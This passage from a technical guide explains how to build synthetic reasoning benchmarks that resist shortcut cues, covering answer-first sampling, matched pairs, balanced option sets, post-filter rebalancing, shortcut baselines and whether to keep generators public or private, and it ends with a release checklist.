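The author of a generator can prevent many artifacts, whereas pruning can only delete items from a finished test. The order of the steps matters because a later step can undo an earlier one. This section again uses the warehouse puzzles as its example.

### Listing what a solver can see

A designer can't control a feature that nobody has thought of, so the first step is to list every feature a model could use to predict the answer without doing the task.

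| Visible feature | How it can give the answer away | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, days and wording | One wording goes mostly with "yes" | Draw it independently of the answer |
| Order of the movements | The decisive movement comes last | Shuffle it |
| Number of movements | Long puzzles end with more stock | Draw it before the answer |
| Share of removals | Many removals suggest a low stock | Balance it against the answer |
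| Values of the options | The right number is in the middle | Draw the options as a set |

The generator can choose names and wording freely, so they are easy to keep independent of the answer. The share of removals is harder to make independent, because the puzzle's arithmetic ties it to the answer.

Such lists tend to include only simple counts. CLadder's strongest pattern was a comparison between two numbers, which no count would reveal. A feature can also be measured in several ways. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) uses the same kind of logic puzzles that Zhang and colleagues gave to BERT. Earlier researchers had balanced the unprovable puzzles by depth, measured backwards from the statement to be proved. Depth measured forwards from the facts was still heavily skewed towards shallow puzzles, and a model could use that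 skew to predict the answer.

### Choosing the answer first

If a generator samples the numbers and then computes the answer, the arithmetic determines how common each answer is. Choosing the answer first lets the designer control this directly. Syn-Ledger, the set of generated arithmetic tasks that Zhu and colleagues used to test agents, has five types of calculation and 64 possible answers, all two-digit numbers. The generator uses each answer once per type, then samples amounts that produce it. Always guessing the same answer within a type is therefore right at most one time in 64, or 1.6%.

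Choosing the answer in advance doesn't by itself make the other features independent of it. In the logic puzzles, the number of rules still predicted the answer the generator had chosen. A warehouse generator that starts from an answer of 90 remaining crates may need large deliveries to reach it, so large numbers in the text would suggest a large answer. Something visible has to vary with the answer, or the puzzle would have no solution, but only the full combination of numbers should reveal it. It helps to draw the opening stock, the number of movements and their directions before the answer, and to adjust the sizes of several movements instead of one.

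Drawing every possible puzzle with equal probability favors large puzzles, because they vastly outnumber small ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated that more than 99.99% of the puzzles drawn this way would have the maximum of 30 predicates (the properties that facts and rules refer to) and 120 rules, so they drew the size of each puzzle first.

It also helps to separate content from presentation in the code. Zhu and colleagues keep filenames, folders and table formats in a separate file, and a fixed program combines these with the ledger records. They can then change how a task looks without changing its answer, which makes it easy to produce the neutral and reversed versions of a test.

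### Drawing the options as a set

Many designers make wrong options by introducing one error into the right answer. In *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), a set of visual puzzles with five candidate solutions, each wrong candidate breaks exactly one rule that the correct one obeys. The paper presents this as a safeguard against superficial matching. But if the wrong candidates break different rules, the correct one may be the most typical of the five, as in RAVEN. A probe given only the five candidates would show whether this happens.

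Numerical options can have the same flaw in a less obvious form. Suppose a warehouse opens with 40 crates. A lorry takes 6 on Monday, another brings 14 on Tuesday, and a third takes 9 on Thursday, which leaves 39. To represent realistic mistakes, a designer might make the wrong options the results of skipping one movement: 45, 25 and 48. These differ from 39 by 6, 14 and 9, which are the amounts moved. No other option has this property, so a model can pick out 39 without using the opening stock or knowing which lorries brought crates. A probe given only the options would miss this shortcut because it also depends on the amounts in the text.

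The attribute bisection tree solves the problem for figures by giving every option the same relation to the rest. For numbers, the generator can draw four evenly spaced values, choose one at random as the answer, and only then write a puzzle that leads to it. If it instead started with an answer of 5 and spaced the options 7 apart, any smaller option would be negative, so small answers would always be the lowest option. The drawback of evenly spaced options is that a wrong choice no longer shows which mistake the model made.

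### Making matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two items that differ only in what decides the answer. For example, an item about the same warehouse could ask whether more than 35 crates are left on Friday. There are 39, so the answer is "yes". If the two verbs are swapped, so that Tuesday's lorry takes 14 crates and Thursday's brings 9, only 29 are left and the answer is "no". Both puzzles contain the same words and numbers, so they can't be told apart by counting either.

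Vompa and Tammet made pairs of logic puzzles with a program that edits each puzzle until its answer changes. To make a provable statement unprovable, the program removes rules or facts and usually adds harmless replacements. To do the reverse, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. The table shows how strongly three features correlate with the answer in puzzles from the generator that samples the rules first. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

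| Feature | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Rules that conclude the statement in question | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

The first feature is almost useless in the combined data, but the other two still carry some information. The middle column also shows a danger that Vompa and Tammet acknowledge. Suppose 70% of the long puzzles are provable in the original half and 30% in the edited half. Length then doesn't help a model that can't tell the halves apart. But a model that recognises edited puzzles can guess that long original puzzles are provable and long edited ones are not, and score 70% on the long puzzles in both halves.

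A safer method is to generate both members of a pair by the same process. The warehouse generator can write the puzzle with blanks for the two verbs, then choose at random which verb goes in which blank. Neither version is an edited copy of the other, so there are no traces of editing to find.

The pairs changed what models learned. A small model that had to answer without writing out its steps scored 87.9% on ordinary puzzles when trained only on ordinary puzzles, but 55.7% when its training data also included the edited ones. Much of the higher score probably came from cues that stopped working once the edited puzzles were added, although the mixed data may also have been harder to learn from. After two further changes, including training on worked solutions, the model scored 98.4% on ordinary puzzles with or without the edited ones in its training data. On puzzles from the answer-first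 generator, it scored 85.7% when trained with the edited puzzles and 81.0% when trained without them.

Matched pairs don't block shortcuts that use the deciding part itself. In the warehouse pair, a model can check whether the largest movement is a delivery, and answer "yes" if it is. Suppose each puzzle has m movements of different sizes, the generator picks two at random to exchange, and the number in the question lies between the two possible totals. The largest movement is one of the two with probability 2/m, and the shortcut is then always right. Otherwise it gives the same answer to both versions and is right once. Its score is therefore

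2/m + ½(1 − 2/m) = ½ + 1/m,

which is 83% for three movements and 60% for ten.

Both members of a pair belong in the same split, either training or test. Otherwise, a model can learn that a near copy of a training item has the opposite answer. Reporting how often a model gets both members right is also useful. A model that uses only what the two items share gives them the same answer, so it scores 50% on single items but 0% on pairs.

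### Checking balance again after the filters

The warehouse generator discards puzzles in which the stock drops below zero. This happens more often in the "no" version of a pair, because its larger movement is a removal. This difference is greatest when the opening stock is low, as in this invented example.

| Stage | All puzzles: yes / no | Low opening stock: yes / no | Share of "yes" with low stock |
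|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 1,000 / 1,000 | 200 / 200 | 50% |
| After the filter | 950 / 750 | 180 / 80 | 69% |
| After randomly discarding surplus "yes" items | 750 / 750 | 142 / 80 | 64% |

In the last row, the answers are balanced overall, but "yes" is still the better guess when the opening stock is low. Discarding both versions of a pair when either fails the filter avoids this, because every group of puzzles defined by a shared feature then keeps equal numbers of each answer.

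Filters can also reveal information about the answer. Syn-Ledger rejects any task whose answer appears as a number in the text, because a model could otherwise copy it. But a model can then rule out every number in the text. If 20 of the 64 possible answers appeared in a task, the chance of guessing correctly would rise from 1.6% to 2.3%. That increase is small enough to accept in return for preventing copying, but a designer should calculate it before accepting the filter.

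Selecting a balanced test from a limited pool can move the imbalance into the remaining data. *FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about pairs of images, limits no-change questions to 55% of each test category. Change questions were rare in several categories. The leftover pairs became training data, in which almost all of the 669 questions about depth order are no-change questions. A model trained on them could learn to assume that nothing has changed, a habit the test was designed to penalise.

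### Choosing which features to balance

Ten features with two values each can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. A test of 10,000 items has about ten items per cell, or five for each answer if the answers are exactly balanced. Twenty features give more than a million cells, most of which would be empty.

Ten items are too few to show whether a cell is balanced, because the standard error of the share of "yes" answers is about 16 percentage points. Even if the generator tosses a fair coin for each answer, the more common answer in a cell of ten will account for about 62% of the items on average. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,500 items per cell, or 2.56 million in all.

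Generating items at random and discarding the surplus quickly becomes wasteful when many features must be balanced together. Suppose ten features each predict the answer 60% of the time, and are independent once the answer is known. Each feature then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the cell where all ten point to "yes", the odds are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, so about 98% of the answers are "yes". Balancing one such feature requires generating 1.25 times as many items as the designer needs, while balancing that cell requires about 29 times as many. The logic puzzles of Zhang and colleagues have cells that are even more lopsided.

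Balancing features two at a time requires far fewer items than balancing every combination of all the features. Ten binary features form 45 pairs with four combinations each, and in a set of 10,000 items, each combination has about 2,500. However, pairwise balancing misses patterns that depend on three features. If the answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of three features are present, every pair of features looks balanced, but the three together determine the answer.

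A designer therefore has to choose which features get cells. Features that the generator can assign at random, such as names and wording, don't need them. Among the others, priority should go to features that a model can read off easily and that are predictive in a probe. If only three features remain, there are eight cells with 1,250 items each.

Even complete balance covers only the features the designer chose to balance. Syn-Ledger's neutral version balances all 32 combinations of five document features, so no combination shows whether a document is necessary. But in each task, the two necessary documents have opposite values on all five features, and each shares its values with five unnecessary documents. A model that has found one necessary document can therefore look for the other among the six with the opposite values, instead of among all eleven that remain. Balancing the features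 of single documents doesn't remove this pattern, because it is a relation between two documents.

### Making every step count

A puzzle with a correct answer and a valid long solution can still have a short one. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) points out that logic puzzle generators that plant a proof don't check which of its steps are required, so another rule in the puzzle may lead straight to the conclusion. The paper catalogues proof fragments that are known to allow a shortcut and has the generator avoid them. A slower check that works for almost any generator is to delete one premise at a time, solve the puzzle again, and see whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues do something similar by replacing each of the two necessary documents and confirming that the answer changes.

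Some of the words in a question may also be unnecessary for answering it. In gSCAN, an agent on a grid follows commands such as "walk to the red circle". If the grid has only one circle, the agent can ignore the colour. According to *ReaSCAN* (2021), the colour and shape words were necessary in only 62.5% of the examples in one of gSCAN's tests. The paper's redesigned benchmark uses longer commands and adds objects that partly match the command, so that the agent needs more of the words to identify the target.

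This requirement creates its own shortcut if applied too strictly. Suppose every movement in a yes-or-no warehouse puzzle has to be decisive, meaning that leaving it out would change the answer. If the answer is "yes", leaving out a removal only raises the stock, so the answer stays "yes". Every movement in a "yes" puzzle would therefore have to be a delivery, and every movement in a "no" puzzle a removal, so a model could get a perfect score by reading the verb of a single movement.

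Asking for the exact number of crates avoids the trap, because leaving out any movement then changes the answer. If the question has to be yes-or-no, the designer can run a program that skips one step and limit how often that program is right across the whole test. *FlowBench* does this for the shortcut of assuming that an object ends up on the side it moved toward. Its selection rules cap the shortcut's accuracy at 65% on left-right questions, and in the final test the shortcut is right on 105 of 193, or 54%.

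### Running shortcut baselines before release

Koussios and colleagues tested PetriBench, their benchmark about networks of places, transitions and tokens, by fitting a separate linear model to each task. They gave the models only simple statistics, including the numbers of places, transitions, arcs and initial tokens. For the two tasks with numerical answers, they also included numbers stated in the question. The table gives each model's accuracy under five-fold cross-validation minus that of a trivial guess, in percentage points.

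| Task | Type of answer | Gain over a trivial guess |
|---|---|---|
| Can the number of tokens grow without limit? | Yes or no | −3.83 |
| Can the net get stuck? | Yes or no | −4.83 |
| Can this transition ever fire? | Yes or no | +4.00 |
| Can this transition always fire again later? | Yes or no | +2.50 |
| How many arrangements can the net reach? | Number | +0.08 |
| How few steps does a target need? | Number | +1.08 |

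None of these gains suggests a large shortcut. The benchmark has 600 questions for each yes-or-no task, so the standard error is about 2 points if the scores cover all of them. A gain of 4 points is then two standard errors, and at least one of four useless models would gain that much by chance about 10% of the time. Koussios and colleagues have the generator, so they could check the gains on 10,000 new questions of that type, which would reduce the standard error to half a point.

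The negative gains may come from the exact balance of the answers. Suppose 300 of 600 answers are "yes" and a test fold of 120 happens to contain 65 of them. The other 480 questions then have 235 "yes" and 245 "no" answers. A model with no useful information will lean towards "no" and score 55 out of 120, or 46%. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled answers would show what a useless model scores, which is a better baseline than 50%.

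The check has other weaknesses. A linear model can't use most combinations of features, and the listed features don't include properties of the transition a question asks about, such as the number of arcs leading into it. For the numerical tasks, Koussios and colleagues used ridge regression, which predicts an average, and rounded the result. If a net's statistics narrow the answer to 4 or 10, each equally likely, this method predicts 7 and is always wrong, while guessing 4 would be right half the time. A random forest that chooses among the possible answers would be a tougher test and would take little longer to run.

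A designer should run these baselines again after every change, even seemingly harmless ones such as a new template or a stricter filter. The designer should also set the acceptable gain in advance, and confirm a suspicious result on fresh items before redesigning anything. The final test file needs its own check because it can contain patterns that arose by chance. When a probe finds a pattern, Brown and colleagues leave the response to the designer, who can diversify the answers, rewrite the questions or accept the bias.

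### Public and private generators

After their study of CLadder, Clarke and colleagues suggested three options for future benchmarks:

- Build a generator so faithful to its subject that its patterns also hold in the real world.
- Keep the generator and its output private.
- Compare language models with a simple model trained on the public data.

Clarke and colleagues think a generator is unlikely to be fully realistic unless real systems produce its data. Full realism would also suit only some purposes, because a model can still gain points by guessing the usual answer. Most apples in GQA are red, for example, so a model that guesses "red" when asked an apple's color will usually be right.

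Keeping the generator private prevents developers from training on its output, whether deliberately or by accident. The examples have to be private as well as the code, since 2,000 CLadder questions were enough to bring four open models above 80%. Keeping only the random seed secret hides the particular items but none of the patterns. Even a fully private test loses some of its protection when it is used, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer.

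The main drawback of keeping a generator private is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Clarke and colleagues needed CLadder's code to find some of the benchmark's patterns and to generate new questions for measuring them. If the generator had been private, only its designers could have done this, and they had already missed the patterns.

Many designers publish their generators. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument, includes its generators and a fixed test of 1,440 items, kept separate from the generated training items. This prevents a model from training on the test items, but both sets still come from the same generators. Koussios and colleagues also published their generator and recommend testing on newly generated items, but these would still come from the same generator as any training items.

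A benchmark with a public generator needs a trained baseline. On CLadder, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the random forest baseline only with reasoning turned on. Even that doesn't prove the model reasoned about causes, since a better baseline might have matched its score.

A private generator seems the better choice for a test used to choose between commercial models, if independent auditors can inspect the code and publish their baseline scores. The designers can release the generator when they retire the test, so others can check the old results. For research and training, the benefits of open code probably outweigh the risk. A designer can also combine the two by publishing one generator and keeping a second private, with its own templates, sampler and distractor routine. Holding out only the templates would not be enough, because the private items would still contain the public generator's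 other patterns.

### Release checklist

1. List the visible features, including comparisons, ratios and relations between parts of an item.
2. Fix the answer distribution, and draw names, wording and layout independently of it.
3. Draw the answer options as a set, then choose the correct one at random.
4. Produce both members of each matched pair by the same process, and keep them on the same side of every split.
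5. Apply filters to whole pairs, then measure the balance again within each question type.
6. State which features and combinations the design balances, and which it doesn't.
7. Run programs that skip one step of the solution, and report how often they are right.
8. Train a linear and a non-linear probe on each part of the input, with shuffled answers for comparison.
9. Repeat the probes after every change and on the final file.
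10. Publish the baseline scores by question type, with the version of the generator that produced the test.
11. Decide who may see the code and the examples, and who will audit them.
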